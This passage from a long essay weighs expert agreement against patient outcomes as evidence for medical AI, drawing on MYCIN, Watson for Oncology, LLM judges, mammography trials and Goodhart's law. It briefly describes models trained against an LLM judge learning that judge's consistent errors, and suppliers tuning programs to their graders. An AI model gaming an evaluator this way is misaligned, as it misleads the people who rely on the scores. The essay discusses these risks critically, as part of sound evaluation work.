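| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% in the third study is not directly comparable with its earlier 75%, which was the share of cases in which a majority of evaluators approved. On that measure, MYCIN scored 70% in the third study, close to its previous results. Blinding therefore did not obviously raise its marks, although the cases were different and probably harder. The third study also compared MYCIN with Stanford specialists, who averaged 44% on the same measure, and showed that a score that had looked mediocre for an expert program was higher than most experts achieved.

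Blinding made that comparison fair. If the evaluators had known which prescriptions came from a computer, they might have marked them down for that reason, or been lenient because they expected little of a computer. Scoring human prescribers too avoids the problem of generous counting that affected the Watson studies, since accepting "reasonable alternatives" raises everybody's score and gives the program no special advantage.

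MYCIN's developers originally wanted majority approval in at least 90% of cases before releasing it for clinical use. No prescriber in the study came close to that. A hospital that insisted on this threshold would have rejected a program that performed about as well as the specialists it would otherwise have consulted. The best argument for using experts' agreement with each other as the benchmark is that people who choose a threshold without measuring human performance tend to overestimate how much experts agree.

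Blind rating also allows a machine to beat the experts, because a blinded third party can prefer the machine's answer. Simple matching rules this out by treating the expert's answer as right by definition. O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend blind rating for this reason when correctness is hard to judge and experts vary.

MYCIN scored highest, but its lead over the best human was two ratings out of 80. Even if all 80 ratings were independent, the margin of error on its 65% would be about ten points either way, and ratings of the same ten cases are not independent. The study therefore supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists, but not that it was better.

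There is also some evidence that other specialists would have done better. In 1979 a graduate student, Reed Letsinger, used the evaluators' recommendations to score them against each other. They averaged about 70%, and half scored above the highest-scoring prescriber, which was MYCIN in the published ratings. They may have had an unfair advantage, since they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. *The Problem of Evaluation* says elsewhere that faculty specialists received "at best a 70-80% rating", which doesn't fit the published scores for the Stanford faculty.

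### How much a divided panel can show

Letsinger also found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. The evaluators accepted 53.5% of prescriptions overall, so two people answering independently at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. That gives a kappa of a little under 0.2, which means the specialists agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

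This is a serious problem for the view that a machine should match experts as well as they match each other. The less the experts agree, the easier the standard is to meet, and if they agreed no more often than chance, a coin flip would meet it. Disagreement also pushes everyone's scores towards the middle. If the eight evaluators split evenly on every prescription, good and bad prescribers would all get four votes. MYCIN may have looked like the specialists partly because the panel was poor at telling prescribers apart.

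However, the evaluators ranked the student last and the resident well below most of the specialists, without knowing who had written what. The student also missed a treatable cause in three cases, more than anyone else. Individual ratings were noisy, but averaging across eight people and ten cases evidently preserved some information about skill. Studies that rely on a panel should include weaker performers among the people being rated, because a panel that can't distinguish a student from a professor is no use for judging a machine.

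The laboratory eventually identified the cause of each infection, which also gave the study something closer to a correct answer. By that measure MYCIN, the actual treatment and three of the faculty were all perfect, so the measure could not distinguish between them. Doctors could also score well on it by prescribing every drug. In eight of the ten cases the treating physicians had given two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Specialists can weigh the harm of unnecessary drugs against the danger of missing the cause, but a score based on the laboratory result leaves out that trade-off.

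In three cases, MYCIN failed to win majority approval because it recommended penicillin alone, while at least half of the evaluators wanted broader antibiotic cover until the laboratory results came back. Penicillin would have worked in all three. The ratings cannot settle whether the evaluators' caution or MYCIN's narrower treatment was the better choice.

### Nine steps from design to release

MYCIN's developers never proposed that a good score against experts should be enough to release a program. They set out nine steps:

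1. Design the system, and state its long-range goals and how to measure success.
2. Build a prototype to show that the approach is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases.
4. Formally evaluate its performance.
5. Formally evaluate whether users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period in one setting.
7. Carry out follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Adapt it for wide distribution.
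9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance.

Researchers compare the system with experts in step 4. In step 7, they measure its efficiency, cost-effectiveness and effect on the work it was meant to help with, often by comparing the time before and after its introduction.

The order matters because developers can rely on the results of earlier tests when they interpret later ones. If doctors ignore a program that has already matched the specialists, its developers know to look for the fault in the interface, the speed or the way it fits into the working day. If they had skipped step 4, they could not tell whether doctors were ignoring the program because it was slow or because it was wrong. This order is also more ethical because it reveals bad advice while the program is being tested on case files, before it can affect patients.

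In 1984 the developers could name only a few expert systems that had reached step 4, and "essentially" none that had been formally tested at step 5. Watson for Oncology reached step 9, although most of its published evidence belonged to step 4.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN did well in its third study, but doctors never used it routinely. An obvious objection is that the study must have tested the wrong thing. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' book, explains that they had deliberately separated the quality of the advice from everything else that affects a program's usefulness, so the study gave "no information about whether the system would be used in practice". They still regarded high performance as indispensable, and therefore worth testing early.

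MYCIN's developers never tried it on the wards, because they expected doctors to reject it for reasons other than the quality of its advice. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the same book, most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, although the developers had evidence that their choices were often poor. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The program also covered too few infections, two of its medical experts were leaving, and the developers had become more interested in other research.

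A later workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, gives legal concerns and the 30 minutes of data entry as the reasons. The developers agree about the data entry time, but they describe the legal question as minor and the main problems as more mundane.

The reply works as a defence of the test, which isn't faulty for failing to measure something it wasn't designed to measure. It defends the project less well, because the developers admit they had believed that a proven need and good performance would be enough for doctors to adopt the program. "In retrospect, that was naive," they wrote. Before designing their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, they studied the clinic's routine. ONCOCIN replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, took five to seven minutes, and went into limited use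 at Stanford in 1981.

MYCIN's good result was also short-lived, because new antibiotics had made its knowledge out of date within five years after its developers stopped work on it in 1978. Shortliffe has since argued for more demanding evaluation than people usually take MYCIN's success to support. *Understanding the evidence for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Jackson and Shortliffe, 2025) recommends repeating the whole sequence of tests, from technical performance to workflow to impact, whenever conditions change. In *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* (2023), Shortliffe calls it "short-sighted" to evaluate decisions alone and warns that companies under financial pressure may skip steps.

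### Expert panels in current medical research

Many medical researchers still use experts as the standard for the reason MYCIN's developers gave. The FDA's database of suspected drug side effects received more than two million reports in 2025, and somebody has to judge how likely it is that the drug caused the problem. There is usually no way to find out whether it did in a single patient. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the consensus of four human assessors on 723 reports, using a standard questionnaire.

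The researchers set thresholds for acceptable agreement in consultation with staff at the drug company GSK. The model reached 95% agreement with the assessors on five of the nine questions scored. On three of those five, agreement was perfect only because the reports never contained the relevant information, so the model and the assessors always gave a zero. The model's overall verdict, from "doubtful" to "definite", matched the assessors' in 45% of cases. Choosing the model's randomness setting separately for each case raised this to 72%, but the score used to choose the setting depended on the assessors' answers, which nobody would have for a new report.

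Three of the four assessors who provided the human reference were master's students in pharmaceutical sciences, and the fourth was a physician who assesses such cases for Novo Nordisk. They may have assessed the cases well, but "agreement with experts" means something different here from agreement with eight nationally known authorities. A 95% threshold, like MYCIN's 90%, is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two assessors agree before they discuss a case.

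Other researchers use expert opinion only where they have nothing firmer. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) used biopsy results as the truth for lesions that had been biopsied, and the judgement of two senior physicians for the rest. This is sensible, but the two groups of patients differ because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious.

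Researchers also have to decide what to do when experts disagree. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, which tested language models as reviewers of exam questions, the standard was the majority view of three experts, or the lowest score if there was no majority. That rule is consistent, but it treats one answer as correct even when all three experts disagree. *Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* offers a better solution, which is to take the median of three blinded specialists' measurements and flag the cases in which they differ by more than, say, ten degrees. In a flagged case, a machine that misses the median has not necessarily made a mistake.

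### Regulators and equivalence

Regulators also accept agreement as evidence, as the FDA does for diagnostic tests that have no reference standard. For software that reads medical images, the reference standard is often the judgement of a panel of radiologists.

The FDA's most common review process for medical devices, known as 510(k), also relies on a comparison. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, but usually doesn't have to show that patients live longer or recover faster. The argument for this is that if the older device is acceptable and the new one does the same job as safely and as well, a long trial would delay a useful product and teach the regulator little. This depends on the older device being good, and its manufacturer may have compared it with an even older one. Small differences can add up over a series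 of these comparisons, even if each comparison looks acceptable.

### Language models as graders

Much of AI research now relies on the same argument. Developers have no answer key for judging how well a model writes or explains something, and human graders are slow and expensive. Many therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of people. The standard justification is that if the judge agrees with human graders about as often as those graders agree with each other, replacing a grader with the judge should change the results no more than replacing one grader with another.

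Automated grading is attractive when an evaluation needs more judgements than people can practically make. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI research agents, which search for information and write long reports, on 144 questions. Checking the reports against 44,102 specific points required about 700,000 judgements across all the agents. At a minute each, these would take one person nearly six years of full-time work.

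Huang and colleagues instead chose their judge by comparing three language models with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 of these judgements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with a Macro-F1 of 0.893, where 1 is a perfect match. Macro-F1 averages the judge's separate scores on the points that people marked as covered and those they marked as not covered, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. With a third category for partly covered points, the figure fell to 0.806. The researchers adopted the two-category version, partly because agreement was higher.

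Three experts also rated 72 of the reports for breadth, depth and overall quality, to test whether covering these points makes a report good. The benchmark's rankings correlated with theirs at between 0.78 and 0.83. This check is more valuable than matching labels, because a judge can agree with people about which points a report covers even when nobody cares about those points.

However, the replacement argument is incomplete, because a judge can match any one grader as well as another person would and still be a poor substitute for a whole panel. Different people tend to make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out when several people grade the same work. If three graders each err independently on 20% of yes-or-no items, their majority is wrong on only about 10%. A majority vote among three copies of a judge that always errs on the same 20% of items is still wrong on 20%. The problem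 gets worse if developers then train a model to score well with that judge, because the model can learn what the judge consistently gets wrong.

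## The case for testing outcomes instead of agreement

Blinded panels and human comparison scores make a test of agreement fairer, but the standard is still expert opinion. Critics say evaluators must check agreement, like any proxy, against the goal before relying on it. For a cancer program, that means finding out whether patients live longer or suffer less when their doctors use it.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

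Tupasela and Di Nucci made this argument in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (2020), after 14 interviews with doctors, officials and IBM staff in Denmark around the time of the Copenhagen pilot. They ask what could explain a high or low agreement rate.

If Watson and the doctors agree, both may have picked the best available treatment, in which case Watson has confirmed what the doctors already knew. But both may also have missed a better treatment. Their agreement then gives the doctors a false sense of security and encourages the developers to believe the program works.

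When Watson and the doctors disagree, either could be right. The agreement rate is equally low in both cases, even though following Watson would save lives if it is right and lead to deaths if it is wrong. Every case in which Watson improved on the doctor's choice therefore lowered the figure that IBM advertised.

These scenarios are simplified, as Tupasela and Di Nucci acknowledge. Two treatments may be about equally good, so a disagreement does the patient no harm. A Dutch test shows how little we can learn from a mismatch. Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, invented 190 patients with colon cancer to cover the different paths through the Dutch treatment guideline, and entered them into Watson. In 69 cases Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not call for, and in another 96 it listed such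 chemotherapy "for consideration". They found no cases of either kind when they compared the same advice with the American guideline.

These figures show that Watson's apparent tendency to overtreat depended on the choice of guideline. They can't be used to estimate how often Watson would have recommended extra chemotherapy in a Dutch hospital, because the 190 cases were not a sample of real patients. Finding out which guideline is better for patients would require comparing the outcomes of patients treated under each.

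Tupasela and Di Nucci want IBM to test outcomes by following patients for years, and suggest population studies, for which the Nordic countries' national cancer registries would be well suited. Registries would help, but patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice might still differ from the others to begin with, as they probably did in the Qingdao survival study. Random assignment deals with that problem, and a registry could then provide the follow-up data.

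### How far agreement limits accuracy

An agreement rate does give some information about accuracy, provided that the experts' own accuracy is known. Suppose each case has one correct answer, the experts give it in a share *p* of cases, and the machine gives the same answer as the experts in a share *a*. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases add equally to both scores. Any difference in accuracy has to come from the remaining 1 − *a*. At worst, the experts are right in all of those cases. At best, the machine is. Therefore:

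*p* − (1 − *a*) ≤ machine's accuracy ≤ *p* + (1 − *a*)

The machine can reach the upper limit only if *a* is at least as large as *p*, because it can correct the experts only where they are wrong.

If the experts are right 80% of the time and the machine agrees with them 90% of the time, the machine's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Here are three ways in which 100 cases could produce those figures:

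| | Worst machine | Machine as good as the experts | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Agree, both wrong | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Disagree, experts right | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Disagree, machine right | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Machine's accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The worst machine makes three times as many mistakes as the best one, with the same agreement rate.

Higher agreement narrows the range. At 99%, the machine's accuracy must be between 79% and 81%, so a close match with experts who are known to be good is evidence that the machine is good, but it can hardly improve on them. These limits assume that a match means the same answer, which was not true in the Watson studies that counted any of several options as a match.

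A tester can find out whether the machine or the experts are better using correct answers for only the cases on which they disagree, which here is ten in every hundred. Measuring how good either of them is also requires correct answers for at least a sample of the cases on which they agree.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Even the correct answer is only a step towards what patients want. Drug researchers have long faced this problem. A trial that waits for deaths or heart attacks can take years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, a proxy such as cholesterol that they can observe sooner or more cheaply.

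The standard warning comes from heart medicine. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that the patient is at risk of sudden death, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed them. But nobody knew whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested this. The researchers gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

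They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when too many patients died. NEJM Clinician (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, a term that *Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced. The treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate do better, yet the treatment does harm. It sounds contradictory, but it takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 similar patients do not:

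| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 400 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| Patients without frequent extra beats | 600 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 12 (2%) | 54 (6%) |
| All deaths | 52 | 74 |

Patients with extra beats are more likely to die in both groups, and the drug cuts the number of patients who have them by three-quarters. But it makes everyone who takes it more likely to die for some other reason. A researcher who knew only the death rates without the drug would expect 28 deaths with it, but 74 patients die.

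The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to rule this out in 1989. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out his criteria as four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient had adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.

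The imaginary drug meets the first three conditions but fails the last, because patients without extra beats die three times as often if they take it.

Even a perfect correlation is no substitute for the last condition. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show this with a hypothetical trial in which the surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly within each group, but the outcome rises more steeply with the surrogate in the treated group. If the outcome is always twice the surrogate without treatment and four times the surrogate with it, a treatment that lowers the surrogate from 10 to 7 raises the outcome from 20 to 28. They also give the real example of hormone therapy after the menopause. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that it increased heart disease.

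Prentice's last condition is hard to meet when the surrogate is agreement with specialists. Patients whose treatment matched the specialists' choice would have to do equally well whether a doctor or a program chose it, which is plausible because the drug is the same. But the same would have to be true of patients whose treatment did not match. A doctor may depart from the usual choice because of something the patient said, while a program may do so because its list lacks a drug or because it does not account for a risk of bleeding. If doctors depart from the specialists' choice in 20% of cases and each departure shortens the patient's life by a month, while a program departs in 10% and each departure shortens it by six months, the program has the higher agreement rate, but its patients lose three times as much life on average.

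### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening has used two generations of software, and both looked promising before hospitals used them. The older kind, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether each mark needs following up.

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that the early studies supporting CAD were done in laboratories and measured how well the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. In 2001, American radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of screening mammograms. The next year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare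 patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put its cost at over $400 million a year.

Selected mammograms hide the main difficulty: very few of the women screened have cancer. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To benefit from that one correct mark, the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in early detection. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly clears, fell from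 90.2% to 87.2% at the facilities that adopted CAD. That is about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.

Radiologists in that study were still getting used to the software and might have improved with practice. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked at a later period, from 2003 to 2009, and compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the radiologist catches, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

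The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. Perhaps they paid less attention to areas the program had not marked, as an earlier experiment suggested. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from only part of their sample.

Neither American study assigned women at random, so unmeasured differences between facilities could have affected the results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial in England with results more favourable to CAD. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

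The English trial tested whether CAD could replace a second radiologist, while most American clinics had added it to a single radiologist's reading. The trial had no group with a single unaided reader, so it doesn't show how much CAD contributed. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* found that a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a single unaided reader in the English trial would have found about 13 fewer cancers than two readers did. CAD may have made up that difference, which would be hard to reconcile with the American results.

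### The MASAI trial

Lång and her colleagues in Sweden tested a newer program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. They used biopsy results to label the cancers, and included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Transpara could therefore learn from experts' mistakes, unlike Watson for Oncology, which had learned one hospital's preferences.

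Programs of this kind had matched or beaten radiologists in studies of old mammograms, but CAD had also done well in such studies, so the Swedish researchers ran a randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022 they assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the other, Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, along with marks on suspicious areas if the score was 8 or more.

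Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report these results:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated from interim results for about 80,000 women that the reduction in readings would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. If they had judged the new procedure by its agreement with standard double reading, finding extra cancers would have lowered its score.

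However, finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some cancers would never have caused harm, and women treated for them suffer for nothing. Doctors call the detection of these cancers overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues cite tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced the number that appear between screenings.

They therefore made these interval cancers the trial's main outcome. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

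Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20% and succeeded, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later (about 82, compared with 93 in the control group). Altogether, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly alike. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Most of the extra cancers must be either ones that AI caught early, whose counterparts in the control group will be found at a later screening, or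 overdiagnoses.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% (262 of 355 cancers) to 80.5% (338 of 420). Every harmless cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, so it can improve even if no woman benefits.

The characteristics of the extra cancers suggest early detection. Most of the invasive ones were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the in situ ones, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, were high-grade, the type more likely to become dangerous. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the pattern as a sign of real benefit. The next round of screening would test this better, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the first round caught them early. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis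 or deaths from breast cancer. The evidence on workload is stronger because the researchers counted the readings directly.

### Trials are slow, and software changes

People who defend agreement tests reply that outcome trials take too long. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. By then, a newer version of Transpara was available than version 1.7, which the trial had tested.

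Trials also have to be very large when the outcome is rare. If AI reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, researchers would need a trial 11 times the size of MASAI, with about 590,000 women in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If regulators demanded such a trial for every update, each update would be out of date before they could approve it. Clinics that waited for MASAI's final result also went without the saving in radiologists' time.

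But agreement studies go out of date too. Tupasela and Di Nucci found that one Watson study had used version 17.1 and another version 18.9, that many studies did not give a version, and that IBM's website did not explain what had changed. Agreement studies are quicker than outcome studies, but their results for an old version are no more informative about a new one.

MASAI also shows that a large trial need not be very disruptive. The computer system that stores the mammograms automatically assigned women to the two groups at appointments they would have attended anyway, and only 127 of the first 80,160 opted out. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women so that they could learn whether something had gone badly wrong before the main outcome was known. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, but the rate was 6.1.

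Lång and colleagues are also keeping the trial's mammograms and records of what later happened to the women, so that they can test new versions of the AI on this data. This is much faster than running another trial and still judges the AI by outcomes. But it does not show how radiologists would respond to the new version's scores, and if the new version flags a woman whom everyone else cleared, nobody can go back and do a biopsy.

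The choice of old cases also matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update therefore brought the program closer to the radiologists without making it better at finding the cancers they had missed. A test using only cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement.

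### When a proxy is good enough

Few critics want to abolish agreement tests. Keikes and colleagues see their comparison with guidelines as a step before a clinical trial, much as MYCIN's developers did. The dispute is over whether a hospital or regulator can ever rely on agreement tests alone.

In medicine, researchers can rely on a surrogate once earlier trials have shown that changes in it predict changes in the outcome. One method is to collect many trials that measured both and estimate how large an effect on the outcome usually accompanies a given effect on the surrogate. Baker and Kramer warn that there are seldom enough trials to do this well. They also warn against carrying a surrogate over from one class of drug to another. For example, cholesterol was not a safe guide to the effects of hormone therapy, even though statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks.

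A minor update to Transpara, for use by similar radiologists under the same procedure, is a bit like another statin. It would probably be enough to test the update on stored mammograms with known outcomes and then monitor interval cancers. Letting the program clear women without any radiologist is more like a new class of drug, and MASAI did not test it. The change is tempting because radiologists in the interim analysis found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, who accounted for about two-thirds of the readings. But nobody would be looking at those mammograms if the program began to make new mistakes.

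Testing agreement can be enough if the experts' results are known to be good, the match is very close and no single disagreement can do much harm. An agreement rate of 99% then makes a bad outcome unlikely. Watson for Oncology met none of these conditions in most hospitals. Its agreement rates were far lower, a wrong treatment could kill, and nobody had shown that comparable patients lived longer when their doctors' choices were closer to those at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

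The results of outcome trials also have to carry over to new settings. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied CAST's result too widely, to patients with heart conditions it did not study. MASAI took place at a single Swedish centre, where nearly all the radiologists had several years' experience. Much of the saving came from dropping the second reading for most women, so an American clinic that uses only one reader could not expect to save nearly as much.

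## The case that agreement fails once it becomes a target

Suppose a hospital finds that the diagnostic programs that agree most with its specialists also miss the fewest cancers. It then tells suppliers that it will buy whichever program agrees most. The hospital found this link in programs that nobody had built to maximise agreement, so it may not hold once suppliers start trying to do that.

People who take this view expect the link to weaken as optimisation pressure grows, that is, as people select or train systems more strongly for a high score on the proxy. It can weaken for several reasons, but only some leave the hospital worse off than ignoring the measure would.

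### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It illustrates them with wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism can also affect agreement with human judgement.

The simplest is regressional, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck, or for anything else that raises the score without serving the goal. Suppose the hospital tests 50 equally good programs on 200 cases each, and each program would agree with the specialists 85% of the time in the long run. The highest score will typically be about 90%, but the hospital gains nothing by picking the program that got it. If the programs differ, the winner is probably better than most, but not as good as its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild,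 because when programs differ, choosing the winner is still better on average than choosing at random.

Extremal failures occur when the link between a measure and its goal holds over the usual range of scores but not beyond it. Suppose the specialists are right in 80% of cases. Poor programs will mostly improve as their agreement rises, because most of their disagreements with the specialists are their own mistakes. But a program that was always right would agree with the specialists only 80% of the time. Raising its agreement to 100% would mean copying all their mistakes, which would reduce its accuracy to 80%.

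In the causal version, someone acts to raise the measure and changes what produces it. A program and a doctor normally agree because both have read the patient's condition correctly. If the hospital shows doctors the program's answer before they give their own, agreement will probably rise even though the program is no better. Reviewing only the disagreements, as the tumour board in Bangalore did with Watson for Oncology, can also raise agreement without any change to the program. More subtly, a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills may raise their scores on two different tests, but a good score on one becomes a weaker sign of a good score on the other. Similarly, a doctor and a program will agree more often if they follow the same checklist, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that either has understood the patient.

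Adversarial failures involve other people with goals of their own. A supplier paid for agreement can tune its program to the habits of the particular doctors who will grade it, or pass the hard cases to a human, as Doctronic could in Utah. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a perhaps apocryphal story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. People can also exploit a measure without understanding it. Homeowners do this when they accept only the overly generous offers from a company that buys houses at prices set by software, as Zillow did.

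These mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies. Retesting the winning program on new cases removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't fix copied mistakes or stop a supplier who knows which doctors will do the grading.

### Measure, goal and discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a simple model to work out when selecting for a high score stops helping and when it starts to do harm. Each option, such as a program or an answer, has a true value and a measured value:

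measure = goal + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the amount by which the measure overstates or understates the option's true value. They assume that it is independent of the goal, so that knowing how good an option is gives no clue about how far the measure is off. The correlation between measure and goal, ρ, then depends only on how much the discrepancy varies compared with the goal. If ε is the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal:

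ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²), which means that ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

Someone then keeps only the options with the highest measured values. The question is how well the measure still tracks the goal among them, and how good they are on average.

How well the link between the measure and the goal survives selection depends on the tail of the discrepancy between them, meaning how often extreme values occur. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the link weakens slowly. A correlation of 0.9 over all options falls to about 0.65 among the top 10% by the measure, 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top one in a million. With an overall correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula suggests that the link stays reasonably strong until selection reaches the best one in about 50 billion. Even beyond that, the selected options keep getting better as selection becomes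 stricter, although the measure becomes worse at ranking them.

Heavy tails are more dangerous. Under a normal distribution, a discrepancy of four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of two. Under a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of the discrepancy might make it only about six times rarer. Suppose the true quality of the possible answers to a question ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and an automated score correlates with quality at 0.99. The model then gives these averages for the answers that someone keeps:

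| Answers kept, by score | Average quality, normal discrepancy | Average quality, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 |
| Top 10% | 94 | 94 |
| Top 1% | 98 | 94 |
| Top 0.1% | 98 | 83 |
| Top 0.01% | 99 | 67 |
| Top one in a million | 99 | 53 |

Someone who kept only the top 10% would see no difference between the two kinds of discrepancy. But with the heavy-tailed kind, someone who kept only the top one in a million answers would do hardly better than picking at random. An answer needs a score of about 745 to rank that high. Quality can contribute at most 100 points, so at least 645 must come from the discrepancy, and a bad answer is nearly as likely as a good one to have a discrepancy that large.

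Among the top answers, the worse ones tend to score higher. An answer of quality 90 needs a discrepancy of at least 655 to get in, and an answer of quality 10 needs at least 735. Under this power law, discrepancies above a large threshold exceed it by an average of two-thirds of its value. The answers of quality 90 that get in therefore score about 1,180 on average, and those of quality 10 score about 1,235.

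El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies. Selection can become counterproductive once the share of options kept is smaller than about ε, or √(1/ρ² − 1):

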